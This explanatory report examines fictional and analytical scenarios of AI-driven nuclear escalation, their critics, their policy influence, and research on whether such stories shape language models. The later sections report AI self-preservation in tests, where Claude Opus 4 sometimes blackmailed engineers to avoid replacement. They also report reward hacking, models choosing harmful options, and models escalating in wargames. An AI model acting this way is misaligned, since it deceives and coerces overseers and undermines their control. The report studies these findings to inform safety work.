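| Leaders launch nuclear weapons because of what a system told them | None | Not seen |
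| Investigators cannot find out why the system gave its advice | Minab, where officials traced the error to an old classification | Not seen |

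## Why do critics distrust these scenarios, and how do their writers answer?

No real crisis has followed the plot these scenarios share, from a first incident to war, so anyone who believes it is relying partly on the writers' skill. Some critics object that a well-told story seems likelier than it is. Others say the writers misunderstand leaders, war or technology. Several of these critics also write scenarios.

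### When detail misleads

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and its estimates averaged 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations, and its estimates averaged 0.47 per cent.

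The two averages can't both be right. Any future that contains an invasion and a suspension of relations also contains a suspension, so the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. Psychologists call the mistake of judging the combination more likely the conjunction fallacy. Poland was under martial law at the time, so an invasion was easy to picture, and it gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension.

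The same reasoning applies to a long scenario. In the invented example from the start of the report, each of the ten steps is 80 per cent likely to follow from the one before, so the whole sequence has only about an 11 per cent chance of happening. A reader who finds every step likely may mistakenly conclude that the full path to war is likely too.

Johnson (2022), in *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age*, acknowledges that people find an event more plausible when its description is vivid and specific, and wants to put this tendency "to good effect". Johnson argues that policymakers are too sure they can control a nuclear crisis, and that a vivid story can widen their idea of what is possible. The Istanbul experiment gives this argument some support, because it doesn't show which group was wrong. The first group's estimate may have been too low because they couldn't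 think of anything that would cause a break. But a story that corrects one reader's complacency may leave another with an exaggerated fear, and neither can tell from its vividness which has happened.

### Many routes to the same war

Scenario writers can also reply that their case doesn't depend on any one scenario coming true. Johnson says three scenarios in the 2022 article may each look improbable or preventable alone, but together they show how new technology could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous.

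The arithmetic can support this. Suppose ten routes could lead to the same war, each with the 11 per cent chance worked out above. If the routes are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about 32 per cent (0.893¹⁰), so the chance that at least one leads to war is about 68 per cent.

Researchers have proposed many ways AI could cause escalation. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists miscalculation by machines, accidents, the speed of AI-enabled warfare and systems that bypass the points where people could stop an escalation. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises the argument that AI could change how states see the balance of power, or lead defence planners to rely on recommendations they can't examine.

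It is doubtful that the routes are independent. If all ten begin with the same few steps, they all fail whenever one of those steps fails. The table uses the same invented figure of 80 per cent and assumes the steps the routes don't share are independent.

| Steps shared by all ten routes | Chance that at least one route leads to war |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 8 | 17% |
| 10 | 11% |

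Johnson's three scenarios from 2022 have different triggers, but all assume that the United States and China are already in a crisis and that each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression. In the first, China rehearses a nuclear strike on Taiwan and then discovers an American cyber intrusion meant to find out whether the rehearsal was real. In the second, an unknown group attacks both countries' warning satellites, and each government blames the other. In the third, people working for Russia spread false reports about Chinese missile movements. The second and third also depend on Beijing striking first because it expects to lose its weapons, so both would fail if Chinese leaders were more patient.

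The assumed 80 per cent chance of each step matters even more than the assumed independence of the routes. If each step had only a 50 per cent chance, even ten fully independent routes would lead to war about 1 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the real figures, so the calculation can't show whether war is likely. But anyone who argues that "there are many ways this could happen" still has to show that the ways are different enough and that each has a reasonable chance.

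### Would a leader listen to a machine?

P. W. Singer, who coined the term FICINT with August Cole, is also a prominent critic of AI escalation scenarios. In his June 2026 AI Frontiers commentary, he argues that no government will let a machine decide on nuclear war.

Apart from the legal limits, Singer's main reason is political. Leaders are usually confident in their own judgment. They wouldn't let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, he says, so they certainly wouldn't let one order a nuclear strike. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch.

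Singer also thinks armed forces have little use for AI in this role. In an ordinary war they have to find moving targets, hit them and check that they hit them, whereas nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have mostly chosen in advance. He compares the first task to finding a needle in a moving haystack and the second to setting fire to a haystack in a field. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The study is good evidence of what those forces buy openly, but they would be unlikely to publish requests for a secret nuclear programme.

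He then describes three dangers he considers more realistic. The first is an arms race in which governments see second place as defeat. Before the First World War, Germany launched just under 59 per cent as many capital ships as Britain, yet Britain still had to fear its navy. China has long deterred the United States with far fewer nuclear warheads, and its roughly 600 are now about 16 per cent of the American total. But governments seem to believe that a country 41 per cent behind in AI would be helpless, so they treat each breakthrough by a rival as an emergency.

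The second danger is misperception. Inspectors can count a rival's ships and missiles, but nobody can measure how good its AI is or predict how that AI will behave when it meets their own. During the Cold War, many Americans believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" that didn't exist, even though bombers and missiles are much easier to count. The third danger is that new missiles leave leaders less time to think.

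Scenario writers can accept nearly all of this. In the four war stories counted earlier, no machine launches a nuclear weapon, and the collision plots need only bad advice and hurried leaders. A RAND specialist quoted by the World Economic Forum (2018) argued that AI could make war more likely even while humans remain in control, because people who think they will lose if they hesitate may have "itchier trigger fingers". Singer's objection does apply to Johnson's satellite scenario, in which China hands some launch authority to AI-powered systems after a cyberattack. A Chinese leader who had spent years gathering power would be unlikely to do that.

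The main disagreement is about advice. Singer also says that leaders wouldn't follow an AI against their own judgment. Experiments on automation bias give him some support, at least for trained people who can check the machine's output. But a president who first hears of an attack from a warning program hasn't yet formed a judgment for it to contradict. Singer notes that leaders under pressure tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear. A program that produces a plan within seconds would often supply those ideas. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, some of the most dangerous proposals came in the first days, and leaders had time to drop them.

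Leaders' trust in these systems may also change over time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a cycle in which people can at first trust a new technology too much and later trust it less than it deserves. If that is right, the risk that leaders will simply obey the systems is greatest while the systems are new, which is when the governments in the scenarios rush them into service.

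RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* takes a position between Singer and the scenario writers. It argues that AI will matter mostly by changing how people think about escalation and bargaining, rather than by making launch decisions. This could help a leader who uses a program to explore several ways out of a crisis, but could equally harm one who asks it only how to win.

### "Kitsch visions of war"

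Some critics think the idea of an AI strategist rests on a mistake about war. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, whose subtitle refers to "kitsch visions of war", Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue that machine learning uses the wrong kind of reasoning for command. Machine learning is inductive, meaning it generalises from past cases. A program might have learned, for example, that Chinese supply systems usually start up before an attack. Command requires abductive reasoning, the search for the best explanation of an unfamiliar situation from incomplete clues. A good officer might notice that a Chinese ship has just sunk and suspect that Beijing is frightened. Hunter and Bowen think no amount of data or computing power can turn induction into abduction.

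This claim looks too strong in 2026. AI systems now find the causes of unfamiliar software faults, which means searching for the best explanation. But a program can test its guess about a fault by changing the software and running it again. An AI adviser in a missile crisis can't test its guesses this way, and the enemy may be planting false clues. So AI may still be a worse guide to war than its success elsewhere suggests, even if the reason is a lack of feedback rather than the wrong kind of logic.

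The argument does little to weaken the scenarios either. Hunter and Bowen are arguing against people who expect AI to make command decisions well, or to help make them, and they warn that many defence and government leaders share this false view. The collision stories describe just this kind of leader, one who wrongly trusts a bad strategist. The argument does make one detail of *The Machine Beneath* less believable. The American program can't recognise a coincidence at 04:47, but about half an hour later it correctly forecasts how China will respond to a nuclear strike, which is surely harder.

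In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, an Italian army major, applies a similar criticism to a real experiment with COA-GPT, a system that drafts possible courses of action for commanders. The system can save a staff time, but Gallitelli warns against relying too heavily on numbers and algorithms in war, which depends on human will and chance.

### Prediction, judgment and the people around the machine

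Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay make a more moderate argument in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They separate prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgment, which decides what matters and how much. AI makes prediction easier, which makes human judgment and good data more valuable. A program can estimate the chance that a missile is on its way, but somebody still has to decide how large a risk of nuclear war is worth taking to protect a base. They therefore expect wars full of uncertainty and organisational friction, rather than rapid wars between robots.

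In practice, machine prediction and human judgment are harder to separate. Johnson (2022), in an article on automating military decisions, expects the line between them to become increasingly blurred. A recommendation already contains a judgment, because somebody had to tell the system which outcomes to prefer. In *Artificial Escalation*, the designers of TLDR made a judgment about risk long before the crisis when they chose to make it over-react, and the operators may not have known. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, similarly argues that AI-enabled command systems redistribute the thinking between people and machines as well as speeding up the old process. An officer may then be responsible for a decision without having done much of the thinking behind it.

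Lindsay also develops the argument about organisations in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. Commercial AI succeeds partly because business provides plenty of data, many chances to practise and laws that companies mostly obey, whereas war is rare, confusing and lawless. Lindsay thinks films such as *WarGames* and *The Terminator* mislead people by showing a machine that simply replaces a person. New technology usually needs a lot of new human work around it, as the car needed roads, petrol stations and mechanics.

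The main example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automated defence against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on its software because he thought nobody could make it trustworthy. Its programmers would have had to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of battle, and nobody could have tested the system in realistic conditions before its first use. Armed forces normally fix such software problems in the field, as programmers did during the Vietnam War, but a nuclear battle lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that.

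Parnas's objections would make an automated war less likely if they persuaded a government not to build such a system. They also explain well how the war could start if the government built one anyway, as Johnson's fictional governments do, deploying their programs before anyone has finished testing them.

Lindsay's joke that war at machine speed "is just 10 years away, and it always will be" now looks wrong. AI Frontiers mentions a military analysis that called the 2026 Iran war a "90-second war" because each side found, struck and rechecked targets so quickly. But this cycle repeated for months without a quick victory, much as Lindsay expected. The strike on the school at Minab also fits Lindsay's account better than it fits most of the scenarios, because the outdated database and the depleted team of checkers were parts of the human organisation that the software depended on. A scenario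 writer who took Lindsay seriously would write less about the program and more about the people who keep its records up to date.

### Magic technology and a familiar China

Johnson, who has published some of the bluntest criticism of the method, argues that writers of future wars tend to treat new technology as a *deus ex machina*, a device that arrives from nowhere and changes everything. Military thinkers made a similar mistake in the late 1990s, when they expected better surveillance and precise weapons to make war controllable. Johnson adds that many people once predicted poison gas would transform warfare, but it proved less practical than ordinary explosives and fairly easy to defend against.

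The hacking agent in *Artificial Escalation* has the least plausible abilities of any AI in the four war stories. The writers explain how it might reach American nuclear command, but the plot works only if several unknown connections exist and the agent finds them all within minutes, on its first attempt.

Johnson also worries about groupthink. Many stories about a war between the United States and China repeat what American officials already believe about China, and think tanks used *Ghost Fleet*, the novel by Cole and Singer, to argue that the United States should shift its attention to Asia faster. Johnson cites an essay by Mark Jacobsen (2023) on the uses and limits of three novels about such a war, partly to support the point that writers can produce unrealistic and contrived accounts. If the writers have all absorbed the same briefings, that is another reason not to treat agreement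 between their stories as evidence.

Johnson says the 2024 scenarios avoid this because they don't promote a policy and they pay attention to Chinese and Taiwanese politics. That is partly true of the collision story, in which Washington is the first to consider a nuclear strike. But the story's Chinese program is nearly a copy of the American one, and Beijing accepts its advice just as quickly. Singer, however, reads China's plans to mean that its leaders want AI that carries out their orders and lets them direct operations from Beijing. If he is right, a Chinese version of the story might go wrong differently, perhaps because local commanders wait for instructions that arrive too late.

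The last complaint is that nobody can prove a scenario wrong. The historian E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactual history on similar grounds, and Johnson replies that a writer should say what evidence would count against the story. Writers can do this for individual steps. If the experiments on automation bias had found that people never follow a machine's bad advice, for example, the collision plots would be much less plausible. But a writer can't do it for a whole story set in 2030, because if the war doesn't happen, the writer can say it was only ever a possibility.

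In the 2022 article, Johnson also judges a scenario more by whether it changes how people think than by whether it predicts the future. This makes the problem worse, because a false story could do very well by that standard.

### Johnson's rules applied to the collision

In 2024 Johnson set out six requirements for a sound scenario. A fair test of them is the collision story that begins at 06:30 with a coast guard boat, because Johnson wrote it knowing the requirements.

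| Requirement | How the collision story does |
|---|---|
| The technology and its use are feasible technically, politically and in military practice | Partly passes |
| Earlier events and decisions limit later ones | Passes |
| Causes, mechanisms and assumptions are clear and consistent | Partly passes |
| The writer states the underlying assumptions and accounts for them | Partly passes |
| The writer considers other outcomes and unexpected events | Mostly fails |
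| The hypothesis is falsifiable and goes beyond "all other things being equal" | Fails |

The story is best at showing how earlier decisions limit later ones. Both governments rush their programs into service, so nobody knows how the two will interact. Beijing sets a threshold for action in advance, and events cross it within 20 minutes. By the time Chinese leaders consider a strike, their program has already planned one.

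The technology is mostly believable, since armed forces already use software that combines intelligence and recommends actions. But the American program was designed for "non-lethal areas" such as logistics and energy management, and the story doesn't explain how it came to recommend a nuclear strike. The politics are less believable, because Chinese leaders approve an attack on the United States within five minutes.

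The clock times make it easy to see what each program reacts to, but some of the dates look wrong. The nuclear exchange takes place on 12 December 2030, but the collision that causes it "within mere hours" is on 14 June. Taiwan elects a president early in 2030, although its regular elections fall in 2028 and 2032. These dates would be simple to correct without affecting the argument. The ending is a more serious problem. Millions die in a limited nuclear exchange, and then both sides agree to stop. The story is meant to show that fighting between nuclear powers is hard to control, but it never explains how the two sides manage to control it when that should be hardest.

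Johnson lists four assumptions: growing rivalry, intense mutual fear, a larger Chinese nuclear force that leaves both countries vulnerable, and AI in both nuclear command networks. The list omits the assumption the plot most depends on, that leaders will act on a program's advice within minutes. In a note about commanders who delay, Johnson says only that there is no space to explore other outcomes.

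The story clearly fails in its hypothesis, which is that putting AI-enabled weapon systems into nuclear systems makes "unintentional atomic detonation" more likely, "all things being equal". Johnson's own rules discourage that phrase because changing one thing in world politics usually changes others. The plot doesn't quite match the hypothesis either. Leaders authorise the nuclear exchange, so the detonations are intentional, even if neither side wanted the war.

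Johnson could fix much of this by writing the same morning twice, once with the two programs and once with ordinary staff officers, while keeping the collision, the deepfakes and the frightened governments the same. If the officers' version also ended in a nuclear exchange, the AI would not be the cause. If it didn't, readers could see which decision had changed, and researchers could test that decision with real people.

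## What have the stories changed?

Johnson judges a scenario partly by whether it changes how people think. The Citrini memo helped move share prices within a day, but effects on governments are harder to trace, because officials read and watch many things and seldom record what changed their minds. The most convincing evidence would be a chain of named people linking a story to a decision, and among the famous cases only *WarGames* comes close to having one.

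### Reagan's question

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David the weekend it opened, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. In the film, a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity* reports that on 8 June 1983 Reagan described the plot to a White House meeting and asked whether it could really happen. A week later General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told him the problem was much worse than he thought.

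Vessey passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) reports that Latham then became the main author of NSDD-145, the computer-security directive that Reagan issued in 1984. This is strong evidence that the film started the process. Many later accounts repeat the story, but most rely on Kaplan, so they add little further evidence.

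The film had less influence on what the directive contained. Latham was a former NSA analyst, and the directive put the NSA in charge of protecting computers throughout the country, including private ones. Representative Jack Brooks didn't want a spy agency in charge and got Congress to pass a law overriding the directive. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) quotes the directive's stated aim, which was to protect the government's communications and computers. That aim addresses the film's hacker but not its other danger, a military computer that can't distinguish a game from a war.

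BGR's *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller* also connects the film to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, because legislators watched clips of it at hearings. This link is weaker, since Congress also had a real case to worry about. Milwaukee teenagers had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

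### A novel on the reading lists

The novel *Ghost Fleet* opens with a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, and senior American officers told their troops to read it. Foreign Policy's *A Novel About War With China Strikes a Chord at the Pentagon* (2016) reports that by May 2016 the book was on the recommended reading lists of every branch of the armed forces, and people were using it in training sessions and in briefings for National Security Council staff. This is good evidence that officers knew the book.

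It is much harder to show that the book changed what they did. New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military* recounts Cole and Singer's claims that it prompted three government investigations, changes in military training and testimony to Congress, and that a $3.6 billion programme of uncrewed ships was named after it. The name shows that somebody at the Pentagon liked the novel, but DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had begun work on an uncrewed ship in 2010, five years before the novel came out.

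The military's existing views may partly explain the novel's reception. The Diplomat's *The Impact of Fiction on the Future of War* (2019) reports that some military scholars say the novel changed their opinions, but it also quotes a study that treats the reception as a sign of what the military establishment already assumed. Commanders in 2016 were already worried about losing their technological lead over China. By dramatising that worry, the novel helped commanders, and think tanks that wanted a faster shift to Asia, make their case vividly.

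### Two films about AI

President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David in 2023, before signing an executive order on AI that October. In the film, an AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned", the film gave him "plenty more to worry about" (Fortune, 2023).

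Reed was joking about a president who was already concerned about AI. An earlier Fortune (2023) report describes months of preparation for the order. Biden discussed AI at two meetings with his science advisers and two with his Cabinet, and he questioned technology executives and campaigners. A final review of the order, scheduled for 30 minutes, took 70. The film may have added some urgency, but Biden would almost certainly have issued the order without it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

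The Future of Life Institute made *Artificial Escalation* with policy in mind. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told TIME that the film illustrates how AI could fuel escalation faster than people can assess the situation and back down. In November 2023, four months after the film's release, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2023) set out the institute's recommendations to Washington and cited the film in a footnote. The paper called for meaningful human control at each step of a nuclear decision, more hotlines, stricter testing before the military buys AI, and an American promise never to start a nuclear war.

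Members of Congress introduced a bill on nuclear launch in April 2023, three months before the film came out, so the film can't have started the campaign for a law. There is also no public evidence that it won votes for the provision Congress passed in 2024. That provision leaves out much of what the film is about. Tegmark told TIME that "nominal human involvement" doesn't guarantee meaningful control, but the provision doesn't cover advice to the President.

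Chaudhry and Klein also wrote that if an AI reported a nuclear launch, people would be unlikely to oppose its conclusion, whether or not it was right. This claim fits the film better than the evidence. Petrov rejected such a report from a computer, and the West Point cadets rejected most of the wrong advice they received.

### Stories to order

Some armed forces now commission fiction. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, published the series *Stories from Tomorrow* in 2023. Singer's list in *Useful Fiction* also includes a June 2026 story for US Special Operations Command. NATO's Allied Command Transformation published the anthology *Visions of Warfare 2036* in 2016, and West Point's Army Cyber Institute helped produce *Invisible Force*.

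These commissions show that officials think the stories are worth paying for, but the evidence that they work comes mostly from the people who sell them. *Proven Impact*, a page from Cole and Singer's company Useful Fiction, quotes Shane Shorter, the senior enlisted leader of US Special Operations Command, who says that anyone who wants enlisted troops' attention should probably start with a story. That is believable, but a story can hold their attention without improving their decisions. A ministry that chooses the subject is also more likely to spread a worry it already has than to discover a new one.

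No published study seems to have tested whether such fiction changes officials' judgments. Researchers could do so cheaply by giving half a class of officers a story and the other half a briefing with the same facts, then comparing the two groups' decisions in a wargame a month later.

The nearest experiment involved the public. In Good Authority, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe surveying 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, using the term "killer robots" with only some of them. Half the sample said which science fiction films and series they had seen and then gave their views on the weapons, while the other half gave their views first. Neither the term nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on those views overall.

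People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons. Asking about the films first strengthened that opposition, but only among the keenest viewers. This is a good reason to doubt that a frightening label sways most people. It is weaker evidence about the influence of *Ghost Fleet*, because ticking the names of films exposes people to much less fiction than reading a novel of more than 400 pages. Bode (2024) notes in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that researchers still know relatively little about whether such narratives influence the public in different countries.

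### Stories as training data

Language models learn from these stories too. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of books, articles and web pages. In post-training, its developers teach it to behave as a helpful assistant. If the collection is full of threatening generals and rebellious machines, a model in an unfamiliar crisis might continue the story the way such stories usually go.

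One of the two versions of this hypothesis attributes the models' behavior to writing about war. Jacquelyn Schneider, who ran the wargames on nuclear command, said of her team's experiments with language models that "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", referring to the aggressive Cold War general. According to The Decoder, her team suspects that the models learned from literature that dwells on conflict. Panda and Reddie suspect much the same.

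According to the other version, a model trained on many stories in which AIs deceive people and resist shutdown learns that this is how AIs behave, and then behaves that way itself. This idea became known as "self-fulfilling misalignment" after the researcher Alex Turner's March 2025 post *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*.

The experiments of 2025 and 2026 test only the second version. To test the first, researchers would have to train one model with the classic books on nuclear strategy and another without them, then have both play a game like Payne's. Until somebody does, League and Dawson's suspicion that the game's goals cause the escalation is just as plausible.

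### Adding and removing the stories

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained versions of Claude on invented documents. One set said that Claude habitually "reward hacks", meaning it cheats to get credit for a task, and the other said it never does. The version trained on the first set cheated more. But AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* points out that even simple post-training aimed at behaviour removed most of the effect.

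Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The first learned from ordinary text. For the second, they removed most text about AI, which made up about 9 per cent of the collection. They also trained the third on invented documents about AIs behaving badly, and the fourth on invented documents about AIs behaving well in similar situations. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the text and included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

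Each model then chose between an acceptable and a harmful option in each of 4,174 questions about what an AI should do. One question, from *AI 2027*, was whether an AI designing its successor should make it loyal to the developers' aims or to its own. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option before post-training.

| Training text | Questions the invented documents covered | Other questions |
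|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Good-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions the documents hadn't covered. The bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. A model choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so the models that scored 45 and 51 per cent may have had no settled preference rather than a hostile one.

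Removing text about AI did help, which is the best evidence that existing writing does some harm. But the filter took out ordinary discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so the result doesn't show how much of the harm came from fiction.

Post-training reduced the differences without removing them. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the harmful option 34 per cent of the time, and the one trained on good examples 9 per cent. Oddly, the model trained on bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one. In other versions, where the bad examples came late in training, the damage survived post-training.

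These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and Tice and colleagues had the resources to train each only once. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than carrying out a long task with real tools. The study shows that training text can shift a small model's answers, but not how a leading model would behave in a crisis.

Anthropic has tested a similar idea on larger models. In 2025 it found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being replaced. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think the model's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations and left it unprepared for tasks in which it could act. They suggest that it took the test instructions as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs, probably from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet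 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a test had a name other than Claude.

The researchers then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas, cut misbehaviour across three tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent.

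Neither result proves that hostile stories caused the blackmail, since good examples could help whatever the cause was. Anthropic was less careful in public, saying it believed the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (Euronews, 2026). Silicon Canals (2026) presented this as a proven cause, but published a correction in October calling it the researchers' preferred hypothesis.

### Should people stop writing them?

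AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, thinks not. It argues that post-training shapes a model's values more than pretraining does, and that one more story is "a drop in the ocean". The second argument is convincing. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens (pieces of words) of bad examples to get their small effect. A 30,000-word scenario is roughly 40,000 tokens, so matching that amount would take more than 100,000 such scenarios. The first argument is weaker, because the good examples still made a large difference after post-training, though the post-training in that study was simple.

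AI Futures Project adds that if stories shape models, developers can leave harmful ones out of the training data and add good ones. The experiments support this, and they suggest a better way to act on Panda and Reddie's call for more writing about restraint. A few dozen new articles on how to end a war would have little effect in pretraining. Strategists could instead help developers produce large numbers of realistic examples in which an adviser recommends a phone call or a retreat, and researchers could then check whether the model escalates less.

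A more serious objection is that the stories divert money and attention from other problems. Singer complains in AI Frontiers that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons has drawn millions of dollars in research grants from funders including the US Defense and Energy Departments, Anthropic, the MacArthur Foundation and the Future of Life Institute. He would rather see governments regulate hypersonic missiles and teach leaders what AI can and can't do. But he doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to those causes, and the grants are small compared with the billions that armed forces spend on AI.

 

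Attention to the dramatic case can also distort the law. Legislators who ban AI from launching nuclear weapons may think they have dealt with the danger. Stricter testing and better staffing make less dramatic stories, but they would do more than a launch ban to prevent errors like the one at Minab.

*WarGames* did some good because specialists already knew about a real weakness that the President didn't, and because Vessey could check the answer in a week. A viewer of *Artificial Escalation* could ask similar questions, such as which networks connect to nuclear command and what the software may do without approval. Officials could answer them now, whether or not they believe the rest of the plot.
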